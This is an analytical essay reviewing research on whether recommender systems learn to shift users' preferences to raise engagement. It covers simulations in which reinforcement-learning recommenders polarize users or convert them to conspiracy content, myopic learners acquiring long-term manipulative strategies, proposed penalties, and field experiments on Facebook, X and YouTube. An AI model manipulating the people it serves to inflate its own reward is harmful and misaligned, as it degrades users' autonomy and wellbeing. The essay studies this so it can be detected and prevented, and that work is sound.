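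The system has to learn these probabilities from clicks. It needs about 300 users on each strategy to distinguish an average of 1.1 clicks from 1.0 by two standard errors. If the provocative item raised the later probability to 0.81 instead of 0.9, the gain would shrink to 0.01 clicks and the system would need more than 30,000 users on each strategy. Large platforms have that many users, but they also have an enormous number of possible sequences to compare, and a system that never shows the provocative item cannot learn its effect.

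A short horizon isn't always safer. Suppose the alternative to the familiar item is clickbait, which gets a click with probability 0.7 today but lowers the probability to 0.2 tomorrow, because the user trusts the app less. The myopic recommender picks the clickbait and the long-horizon one avoids it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use a similar case and mention that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They find that lengthening the horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since some take many steps, and gives slow influence time to increase reward. It also brings long-term costs into the calculation, so no single length removes every reason to influence people.

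Carroll and colleagues' main example is a man called Bob, who at first rates being shown conspiracy videos at −100. If the system shows them anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates them at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's rating at the time, two steps of conspiracy videos add up to zero and three add up to +100, so any horizon longer than two steps favours converting him. They also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can be in one of two states and can't return from the second. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best the system could get without it, every optimal policy with a long enough horizon makes the change.

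That theorem is probably the clearest version of Russell's argument. It assumes that the system can find the optimal policy and that changed users yield more reward for the system.

### Influence, incentive and learned strategy

Writers on this subject often use "manipulation" for three different things, and evidence for one of them doesn't establish the others.

An influence is any effect that a system has on what its users come to want. Carroll and colleagues define it by comparison with a system that does nothing. If θ stands for a person's state of mind, including their preferences, a policy π (a rule for choosing what to show) influences that person when

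$$P(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. In words, the person's state of mind is likely to develop differently than it would have without the system. By this standard almost every recommender influences people, and so does almost every library.

A recommender has an incentive to change its users when doing so raises its score. The 2024 paper uses a stricter definition, under which the incentive exists only if every policy that gets the best possible score influences the user. The incentive depends on the objective and on how people respond, so it can exist even if no system acts on it.

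A learned strategy is what a particular system has picked up in training. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) proposes a test for whether that strategy exploits the system's effect on users. The test compares the system with the same system trained in a world where recommendations have no effect on what people want later. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the real one exploits its effect on users. Nobody can run this test on real people, because nobody can switch the effect off, but it gives the claim of exploitation a precise meaning. Since BPR's objective doesn't include later behaviour, a BPR model could narrow someone's tastes and still pass.

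### How a myopic learner can pick up a long-term strategy

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how a seemingly easy safeguard against recommenders changing their users can fail. The safeguard is to make the recommender myopic, so that it counts only the next click and gains nothing from what a user does afterwards. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change in a system's incoming data that the system itself causes. In a recommender, this could mean that individual users' interests change, or that some kinds of user leave and the remaining ones are easier to predict.

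They call an incentive hidden when a learner wouldn't act on it even with unlimited training, and revealed when it would. To find out what reveals an incentive, they built a game in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns an agent half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers its reward by a full point in the next one. An agent that always defects gets −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. A myopic agent should defect every time. Cooperation here stands for the behavior people fear from a recommender, which is accepting a worse result now to create a more profitable situation later.

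Ordinary myopic agents almost always defected, as they should. The researchers then added population-based training, a tuning method that runs many learners side by side, regularly compares them, and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still counted only its immediate reward. But learners that happened to cooperate were doing better when they were compared, so the method copied them, and large populations often ended up cooperating. More frequent comparisons made this more likely.

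Krueger and colleagues found that a myopic agent can go wrong even without this tuning. They used Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, with a horizon of one step and a random move 10% of the time. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. If an agent tends to repeat its last move, it usually defects after defecting, which earns −1/2, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. Its averages can therefore make cooperation look about as good as defection, although defection earns more in any given round.

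A company could produce a similar effect without automated tuning. If engineers run several versions of a myopic recommender for a month and keep the one with the best monthly figures, they favour any version that happens to change users profitably. No one has to intend this result, though the selection is much weaker than training because a company can compare only a limited number of versions.

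As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the game, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary myopic agents, although it still reached 20% in one setting with a small population and very frequent comparisons.

The remedy worked poorly in their other experiment, a simulated news site. A small neural network chose the type of article for the top position, and the tuning method judged it by how accurately it predicted clicks. The researchers programmed users to become more interested in any topic they saw at the top, and to come back more often if the top article interested them. With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Typically, only one type of user remained within a few hundred steps.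 The tuned learners caused extra change only once their accuracy passed 60%, which suggests that a learner must be fairly capable to pick up the strategy.

The simulation shows that tuning makes users change more, but it doesn't measure how changeable real readers are, because its users are built to change. It also supplies another visitor at every step no matter how many have left, whereas a real company would presumably notice if all but one kind of user disappeared.

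### A simulated recommender that polarizes its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans come closest to demonstrating Russell's political example. In their causal diagram, a recommendation affects a user's opinions, the opinions affect later clicks, and the clicks determine the reward. They call user tampering "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward by changing the user's opinions. This doesn't mean that any system has learned to do so.

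The opinions in the diagram aren't recorded in the data. In the paper's example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The system has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. An engineer therefore can't remove the problem by deleting a column of opinions from the data.

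In the simulation, a recommender offers a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There are five kinds of user. The "strong left" user, for instance, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever left-wing users see a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing ones rises, to a maximum of 75%, and the reverse happens to right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on field research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization.

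The recommender used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much total reward as possible. It learned a three-phase strategy. With a left-wing user, it spent about the first quarter of the session testing which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked. In the second half it showed left-wing articles to the user, who had by then moved further left. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whom the recommender couldn't polarize, got articles that suited them. It followed the same phases with users who had not been part of the training.

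A rough calculation shows how much this depends on the size of the effect. For the strong-left user, replacing one left-wing article with a right-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks. A right-wing article shown first makes up for that loss only if it makes the user at least 2.6% more likely to click on each of the 29 left-wing articles that follow. Suppose each right-wing article raises that probability by 10%. Then showing seven of them followed by 23 left-wing articles would get about 18 clicks, compared with 12 from showing only left-wing articles. If the effect were 1%, showing only left-wing articles would be the best strategy. And if opposing articles made people more moderate, which is also plausible, the recommender would have no reason to use them this way.

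Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple baseline that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned a similar total reward. They find this worrying because training kept converging on the polarizing strategy even though a comparable alternative existed. The similar reward could also mean that tampering added little reward in this environment. The comparison is hard to interpret because about a third of the baseline's random recommendations would have come from the opposing side, so it polarized users a little by accident.

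Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a basic form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy. The experiment therefore shows that the best policy in this small simulation involves polarizing people, but not that the deep-learning version used by large platforms would find such a policy among millions of items. They suggest testing that next.

A recommender can also gain by changing people in ways that don't make them more predictable. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulated a network of cooperators and cheats, in which people copy successful neighbours and try to replace neighbours who cheat. Engagement, measured as the number of replacements, was highest when the recommender suggested cheats as new neighbours. It was lowest when the recommender suggested cooperators, because people with good neighbours stop looking for new ones. Recommenders trained to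 maximize engagement generally, though not always, left the network worse off.

In most of these simulations, users never resist the recommender's influence. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who do. Each user has an innate opinion between −1 and 1, and the feed keeps recommending articles that express a different one. A user who keeps following the recommendations settles at a weighted average of the two. With an innate opinion of −0.2, articles at 0.8 and a weight of 0.7 on the innate opinion, they end up at 0.1. If they gradually cut back their use, they return to −0.2. They can also limit how far they will drift and keep clicking at a moderate rate. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds the influence of friends and finds conditions in which users are better off adapting like this, even though they see less content.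 If real users behave this way, a long-horizon recommender has less to gain from changing them, since the change can fade and lost visits reduce its reward.

### Estimating a shift before deployment

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that engineers predict how a new recommender would change people before releasing it, and penalize changes that look suspicious.

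In their model, a user has a list of numbers $u_t$ for preferences at time t, each item has a list x, and the two lists give the item's value to the user in the same way as in matrix factorization. The recommender shows a slate (a set of items) $s_t$, and the user picks an item with probability

$$P(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\,e^{\beta\,x^\top u_t}$$

The first factor is how common that kind of item is on the slate. The user nearly always picks the best match when β is large and chooses more randomly when it is small. After each choice, the user's preferences may change in a way the engineer doesn't know.

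The method learns those changes from logs of what earlier recommenders showed and what people chose. A neural network estimates a user's next preferences from their history, and the choice formula uses that estimate to predict what they will pick from the next slate. Training improves the estimate by comparing the prediction with the real choice, so it doesn't require direct measurements of preferences.

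To test a new recommender, the engineer gives the network a user's history, lets the new recommender choose a slate, draws a simulated choice, adds it to the history and repeats. Many runs give an estimate of how the new system would change people's preferences. The method works only if the logs are varied enough, because the new system may create histories that no earlier system did.

Someone then has to decide which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid answering directly. They name a few changes they trust, which they call "safe shifts", and treat large departures from these as suspicious. One safe shift is no change at all. Another is the change that would occur if users saw random slates, which they call the natural preference shift. For a policy π, the distance from a safe shift is

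$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

The formula measures how much more people value the items they choose under the new policy than they would have with the safe preferences. Suppose preferences and items are arrows of length one, and a user values an item at the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. A user's arrow starts at 130 degrees, the recommender moves it to 80, and the user picks an item at 80. They value the item at 1, but with their original preferences they would have valued it at the cosine of 50 degrees, or 0.64, so this choice adds 0.36 to the distance from the initial preferences. The distance stays small if the recommender moves people's tastes without leading them to choose anything their old selves would have disliked.

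The penalized recommender maximizes the sum of three scores, which value the chosen items by the user's current preferences, initial preferences and naturally shifted preferences. The table gives totals over each simulated user's interactions, averaged over 1,000 runs:

| Policy | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural shift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
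| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Carroll and colleagues report that, on the sum in the last column, the long-horizon policy was 35% worse than the myopic one, which was 40% worse than the penalized long-horizon policy. The penalized policy's high sum is unsurprising, since the researchers trained it to maximize that sum. On engagement alone the order is reversed, with the long-horizon policy getting 31% more than the myopic one and the penalized policy getting the least. Comparing the two unpenalized policies is more informative. Planning further ahead increased engagement but led people to items that their earlier selves would have valued at about nothing. The myopic policy moved people in the same direction, but less.

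All of these users were simulated. The researchers borrowed a theory from economics in which people drift toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. They also made users less random in some regions of the preference space, so that a recommender could gain by moving them there. They acknowledge choosing a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to move users. The results show that the method can detect and restrain manipulation where it exists, but not how much of it exists on real platforms. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured this.

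Because the users were simulated, the researchers could compare the learned user model with the true one. Evaluating the unpenalized long-horizon policy with the learned model gave a sum of 8.91 instead of 6.33. The policies still ranked in the same order, but the learned model made the worst one look much better than it was, which is a dangerous kind of error in a safety check. Training the penalized policy entirely on the learned model worked better, and that policy scored 15.52 with the true simulated users.

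The method also needs a formula for how people choose, and nobody knows the correct one for real users. It defines a "preference" as whatever explains a person's choice at that moment, so if someone wants to scroll now but would rather be a person who doesn't, the model includes only the desire to scroll.

### Which changes are unwanted?

People often want their preferences to change. Someone who discovers jazz through Spotify now wants something they didn't want before, and is probably glad. A rule against all preference shifts would treat that change the same as Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories.

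A person's initial preferences are the crudest standard. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a user who becomes interested in politics independently of the recommender but keeps getting a feed based on an outdated model of their tastes. The natural preference shift is meant to allow for such changes. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare people with versions of themselves who could see and absorb everything on the platform, with random slates as a practical substitute. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, find the reasoning promising but the execution lacking. A random feed isn't neutral. If creators have spent years producing clickbait because it ranks well, a random selection of their work will contain a lot of it.

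Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, try to keep preferences stationary. In their model, people move toward items they like and away from items they dislike. If p is a user's preferences and q is the recommended item, both arrows of length one, the new preferences point in the direction of

$$p_t + \eta\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t$$

where η controls how impressionable the person is. Suppose a user barely likes an item, with an affinity of 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1, and η is 0.5. If the system shows only that item, the affinity rises to 0.61 after five recommendations and 0.99 after ten. Maximizing enjoyment therefore becomes almost trivial, because a system can choose anything the user mildly likes and repeat it. No planning is needed, so in this model even a very simple recommender can transform people's tastes.

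Dean and Morgenstern then design a system that keeps users' preferences close to where they started by recommending a mix of items whose effects roughly cancel out. This works if the catalogue is varied enough and the system knows the user's initial preferences, which it can sometimes infer from their reactions. But such a system would also tend to keep a teenager's taste in books from changing.

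Krueger and colleagues distinguish between having no incentive to change people and having an incentive to keep them the same. They often prefer the former, because it still allows people to change their minds when they meet a good argument. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to achieve it. In the paper's example, a person is standing beside a river, on an agent's shortest path. The agent can take a longer route for a small reward, or push the person into the river and take the short one. The paper calculates the agent's reward as if the person had stayed on the path whatever the agent did, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the longer route. For a recommender, the same method would calculate the reward as if the user's preferences had not changed. The recommender could still change people by accident, but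 it would have no incentive to do so.

Ashton and Franklin argue that none of these solutions can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, because that depends on what the user thinks of the change. They propose learning people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. One author dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, so he would welcome a feed that gave him a taste for them. Someone with a guilty pleasure might like a film but wish they didn't. People can also care how a change comes about, and may accept being persuaded by a documentary but object to being worn down by repetition.

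A recommender that could predict an item's effect on a user could ask for permission first, much as film ratings warn viewers before they watch. It could also show users its estimate of their preferences and let them correct it. The ratings of ideal and actual preference that Khambatta and colleagues collected suggest that people can answer roughly this kind of question. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender might then influence users' meta-preferences instead, and they don't know how easy that would be. Asking permission also requires predicting how each item will change each person, a hard problem that the 2022 method tackled only in simulation.

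In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Several of them come apart in the example of Bob, who starts out with no interest in conspiracies:

| Whose judgement counts | What the best policy does | How the rule can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Converts him, if it looks more than two steps ahead | Rewards making people easier to please |
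| Bob at each moment, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Can favour clickbait |
| Bob at the end | Converts him immediately | Ignores everything he wanted before |
| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep an existing conspiracy theorist as he is |
| Bob as he would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people improve on natural drift |
| Every version of Bob that could come about | Leaves him alone | Often permits only doing nothing |

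They place recommenders that maximize total clicks in the first row. RLHF, in its usual form, is closest to letting Bob judge at the end, because annotators rate an answer only after reading it, when it may already have swayed them.

Judging a system by its user's initial preferences can even give it an incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition makes him a poet, and he then finds that he hates the life.

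The last row of the table is the most cautious rule. It allows only policies that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no system, then picks one that no other allowed policy clearly improves on. In Bob's case, the only allowed policy is to do nothing. We can't tell from the numbers whether that is the right answer. If the example were about a child who hates piano lessons at first, instead of Bob and conspiracy videos, the mathematics would be the same, but most people would judge the result differently.

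Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that a rule that so often recommends inaction isn't much use for systems that people will build anyway. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and want to limit it. Their system would maximize an estimate of the person's well-being within several constraints. One limits how far a person's momentary wants, goals, identity and values conflict with each other over time. Another limits how much the person regrets the whole course of events, judged by the preferences they end up with. On its own, the limit on regret would allow turning Bob into a contented conspiracy theorist, so the proposal also needs its limits on how far a system may shift what people want and believe. Kanwal and Tran sketch such a system but leave open how large each limit should be.

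## Field evidence on whether feeds change what people want

In 2021 a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked for evidence of Stuart Russell's claim that recommenders raise their scores by making users more predictable. Russell had listed the resurgence of fascism and possibly the end of NATO among the consequences. The reader accepted that a sophisticated enough system would do this, but doubted that current ones did. They argued that making a person more predictable is hard, so the gain would probably be too small to distinguish from noise, and much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already like to click on. The reader also wanted to exclude cases in which a recommender only tells people about something. Someone who discovers a YouTube channel and then watches fifty of its videos has become more valuable to the system, but may have wanted videos like that all along.

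A commenter in another thread on the forum, *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, guessed that training would produce a recommender that showed no less extreme political content even if such content did nothing to make people's views more predictable, because it also gets clicks straight away. This thought experiment is close to the test that Kasirzadeh and Evans proposed, which compares a recommender with one trained in a world where it can't affect its users. If the guess is right, people could still become more extreme by watching what the system shows them, even if the system hadn't learned to change them. That would weaken Russell's explanation.

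### How far ahead deployed systems look

One reply to the 2021 question pointed out that Facebook had at least experimented with deep reinforcement learning for its notifications. The method optimizes for responses beyond the next one, which is the kind of objective that raises concern in theory. It is unclear from the published account whether a system that optimized only for immediate responses would have done just as well.

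Sending too many notifications eventually lowers engagement, so a system optimizing for long-term engagement may mostly learn a harmless lesson, when not to send them. YouTube has also explored optimizing over longer horizons, partly to avoid clickbait.

Most feeds seem to predict less far ahead. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan describes the core of almost every social media algorithm as a prediction of how likely a given user is to engage with a given post now.

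A company can still select for longer-term effects when it chooses which ranker to keep, as in the simulations by Krueger and colleagues. Narayanan explains that engineers typically test a new version on a random group of users and compare how many open the app on a given day with a control group. In early 2021 Facebook used surveys to train a model that recognized posts people considered "bad for the world". Demoting those posts worked, but people opened the app less often, so the company released a weaker version.

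Such tests rarely run for six months, though, because that is too slow for a company that changes its algorithm all the time. This limits how strongly they select for versions that change people's tastes, since a version that took a year to do so would gain little from this in a test. It also means the company probably wouldn't notice the change.

Even if recommenders have been making people more predictable, they still predict engagement poorly. According to Narayanan, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok. This is weak evidence against Russell's mechanism, because nobody knows how low the rates would be if the feeds had left people unchanged.

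### Turning a feed's algorithm off and on

Researchers can test whether a recommender's feed changes people by randomly assigning them to different feeds. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta did this with consenting Facebook and Instagram users. In one experiment, they replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, reports that people given the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content, but less uncivil content on Facebook.

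A second experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), cut 23,377 people's exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third. Another experiment removed reshared posts. None of these changes had a detectable effect on political attitudes. *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with Andy Guess, one of the researchers, suggests that the algorithm may not be to blame for polarization.

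The chronological feed result is hard to interpret because the feed changed several things at once. Less incivility might have made people friendlier to the other side while more political content made them less friendly, leaving no net effect. The experiment with like-minded sources is a cleaner test of the echo-chamber theory, and it also found no effect.

But all three experiments took something away from people who already used the platforms. If a feed changes someone over several years, removing part of it for three months won't necessarily change them back.

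Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this possibility by turning an algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had started out on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the algorithmic one.

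| | Chronological throughout | Chronological, then algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Algorithmic, then chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritized issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

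Turning the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Turning it off had no detectable effect. On the three opinions in the table, people who had just switched to the algorithm ended up with views similar to those of people who had used it all along.

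Gauthier and colleagues trace part of this to the accounts people follow. The algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear and liberal ones about 3% more likely, while posts from news organizations became 58% less likely. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. Anyone who later returned to a chronological feed would still see posts from those accounts, which helps explain why turning the algorithm off had so little effect.

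To separate this effect from the algorithm's own choices, the researchers worked out what each participant would have seen in a chronological feed at the end of the experiment. For people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm, that feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to measuring a change in taste, because following an account is a choice about what to see in future. But the algorithm may still have introduced people to accounts that already suited them, which is the possibility the forum reader wanted to exclude.

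The people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it over X's default, so they may have reacted differently for reasons the researchers couldn't measure. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits didn't remove the contrast between the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt toward their own party than the other. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary from one researcher's university, suggests that these deeper loyalties may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

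Gauthier's experiment is the best evidence here that an ordinary commercial feed changes people, though it doesn't show that X gained from the change. Engagement rose when people switched to the algorithmic feed, but this could have happened without any change in the users, because the algorithm chose posts that had, on average, nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. The researchers didn't test whether people who had turned against Ukraine's president then became easier to predict or clicked on more posts.

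### Re-ranking feeds without the platform's help

Other researchers have used browser extensions to rearrange feeds in ways that platforms don't offer. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension showed users either more or fewer of them. Either change shifted users' feelings toward the other party by about two points on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Democrats and Republicans reacted alike.

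Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried a longer and broader version. Their extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American desktop users for up to six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. They analysed 9,386 people, each randomly assigned to the platforms' normal rankings or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives moved up posts in which a classifier found "bridging" qualities, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. A fourth used posts that challenge stereotypes about the parties, and the fifth added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics.

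On average, the five new feeds reduced affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one, by 0.027 standard deviations. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. On the thermometer, the gap shrank by 1.5 points, partly because people felt cooler toward their own side. American polarization has risen by about 0.6 points a year over recent decades, so Stray and colleagues compare the effect to reversing two and a half years of that rise. They found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news.

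The result was only just statistically significant, and it was one of ten outcomes the researchers had planned to test. Many people also stopped answering, leaving 3,739 responses to the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups. The effect is more believable because all five alternatives had effects in the same direction and the size is close to what Piccardi's team found.

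For the theory of learned manipulation, the more interesting result is how long people spent on each site. The new feeds reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but *increased* it by 0.32 minutes on X. If X's ranking had been the best possible one for keeping desktop users on the site, no outsider's rearrangement could have increased their time there. A system that has missed a simple improvement of this kind seems unlikely to have found a much harder strategy that sacrifices clicks today to change someone's tastes by next month. (This is only suggestive, because X may have been optimizing for something other than time, and most people use it on their phones.)

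Adding news to feeds reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations, one of the two largest reductions, but users' reports of their experiences on the platforms worsened by 0.068. Stray and colleagues suspect this happened because news is often unpleasant and the added posts displaced ones from accounts people had chosen to follow. The feed that promoted bridging posts and demoted outrage reduced polarization almost as much, by 0.042, without significantly worsening users' reported experiences.

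### What YouTube viewers bring with them

The fear that recommendations radicalize people has centred on YouTube, which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci described in 2018 as possibly one of the century's most powerful "radicalizing instruments". Many researchers have investigated this through audits, in which bots watch videos and record the recommendations. *Systematic review*, a survey of these audits, describes one in which a program could get from videos about martial arts or tiny houses to conspiracy theories by following recommendations.

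Bot audits can't measure how often real people take such routes. Haroon and colleagues' *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* used bots that always played the next video YouTube suggested. Bots with a very right-wing history got more and more far-right recommendations as they went on, although the overall rise in extremity was tiny. The team saw signs of a right-wing bias. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, by Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), also used artificial viewers but reached the opposite conclusion. Such results evidently depend heavily on the details of the audit.

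*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used bots built from the viewing histories of 125 real people, chosen to include many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four bots first watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had actually watched. The other three each chose from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top one in the sidebar.

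On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users had. The difference was small for centrists and large for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news. After about 30 videos, far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar, whether the earlier history was 30 or 120 videos long, but they remained longer on the homepage. The sidebar therefore seems to follow recent behaviour rather than steer users toward a distant goal.

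Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the difference between the bots to the user's own preferences. But years of recommendations may already have shaped each real history, and the person may have reached some of the later 60 videos by picking the most partisan suggestions on the screen. The method measures what the recommender adds to a person's existing tastes but can't determine where those tastes came from.

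The same problem affects the best study of how real viewers reach extreme videos. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020, typically for about four months each. They looked for visits to channels that experts had labelled extremist or "alternative" (such as Joe Rogan's). A small number of people, mostly high in racial and gender resentment, did most of the viewing. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. Only 3% of participants who didn't subscribe to any such channel watched one of these videos because YouTube had recommended it.

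In the X experiment, the algorithm caused people to follow new accounts, which complicates Chen and colleagues' reasonable assumption that a subscription is a sign that someone wants the content. Some of YouTube's subscribers may likewise have found their channels through recommendations, perhaps before YouTube began demoting such videos in 2019. Even 3% of YouTube's users would be a very large number of people.

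Neither study measured whether the videos changed anyone's mind. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments with 8,883 people on a site that looked like YouTube. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four real YouTube recommendations. A balanced recommender offered two videos from each side, while a slanted one offered three that agreed with the previous video and one that didn't. People watched up to five videos, for 23 minutes on average.

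The slanted recommender made liberals' viewing choices 6 percentage points more liberal and conservatives' 12 points more conservative. Choosing at random from the slanted menus would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so in a log of these choices, people's tastes would seem to narrow when only the menu had changed.

Most of the estimated effects on policy views were indistinguishable from zero, although the first three experiments were large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A shift of 0.04 is equivalent to 16% of people moving one step on every five-point question. The exceptions, both in a single experiment on the minimum wage, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. Among moderates, the first video, which they hadn't chosen, affected opinions more than the recommender did.

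The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory directly by showing some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos and others a sequence that stayed equally extreme. The escalation made no detectable difference. Liu and colleagues caution that they studied two familiar political issues over a short time and can't rule out effects from long exposure or on a small, susceptible group.

### Whether small effects add up

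The field evidence is fairly reassuring if taken at face value. Tens of thousands of people have taken part in these experiments, and none of the feeds produced the rapid, widespread radicalization that some critics described. Even the experiments designed to shift attitudes moved people by only a point or two on a 100-point scale.

Six-month experiments could miss larger long-term effects, because someone who has used a feed for ten years has had twenty times the exposure of anyone in such an experiment. If a feed shifted people by 0.03 standard deviations every six months and the shifts added up, after ten years it would have moved an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 73rd. If the effect levelled off after the first few months, the person would stay at about the 51st. No experiment has run long enough to show which is closer to the truth.

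There is one hint that the effects level off. Piccardi's team found a shift of about two points after ten days, while Stray's found 1.5 points in an experiment that lasted about eighteen times as long. The comparison is rough because the two teams changed the feeds in different ways, but an effect that grew at a constant rate would probably have produced a larger shift in the longer experiment. Stray and colleagues also think they measured a settled effect, because users usually adjust to a new ranking within about three months. However, one period of exposure can influence the next through the accounts that users newly followed on X.

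Even a ten-year experiment would miss some effects if it changed only a few people's feeds. Narayanan thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the algorithm or the users cause a problem such as rabbit holes, because the two keep reacting to each other. American politicians, for instance, learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. Suppose a ranking algorithm encourages this and researchers give half of their participants a different feed. Both groups still live in a country with ruder politicians, so comparing them misses that part of the algorithm's effect. Stray's team expects a platform-wide change to have a larger effect than their experiment did, because people's friends would see different posts too and creators would have a reason to write more constructively.

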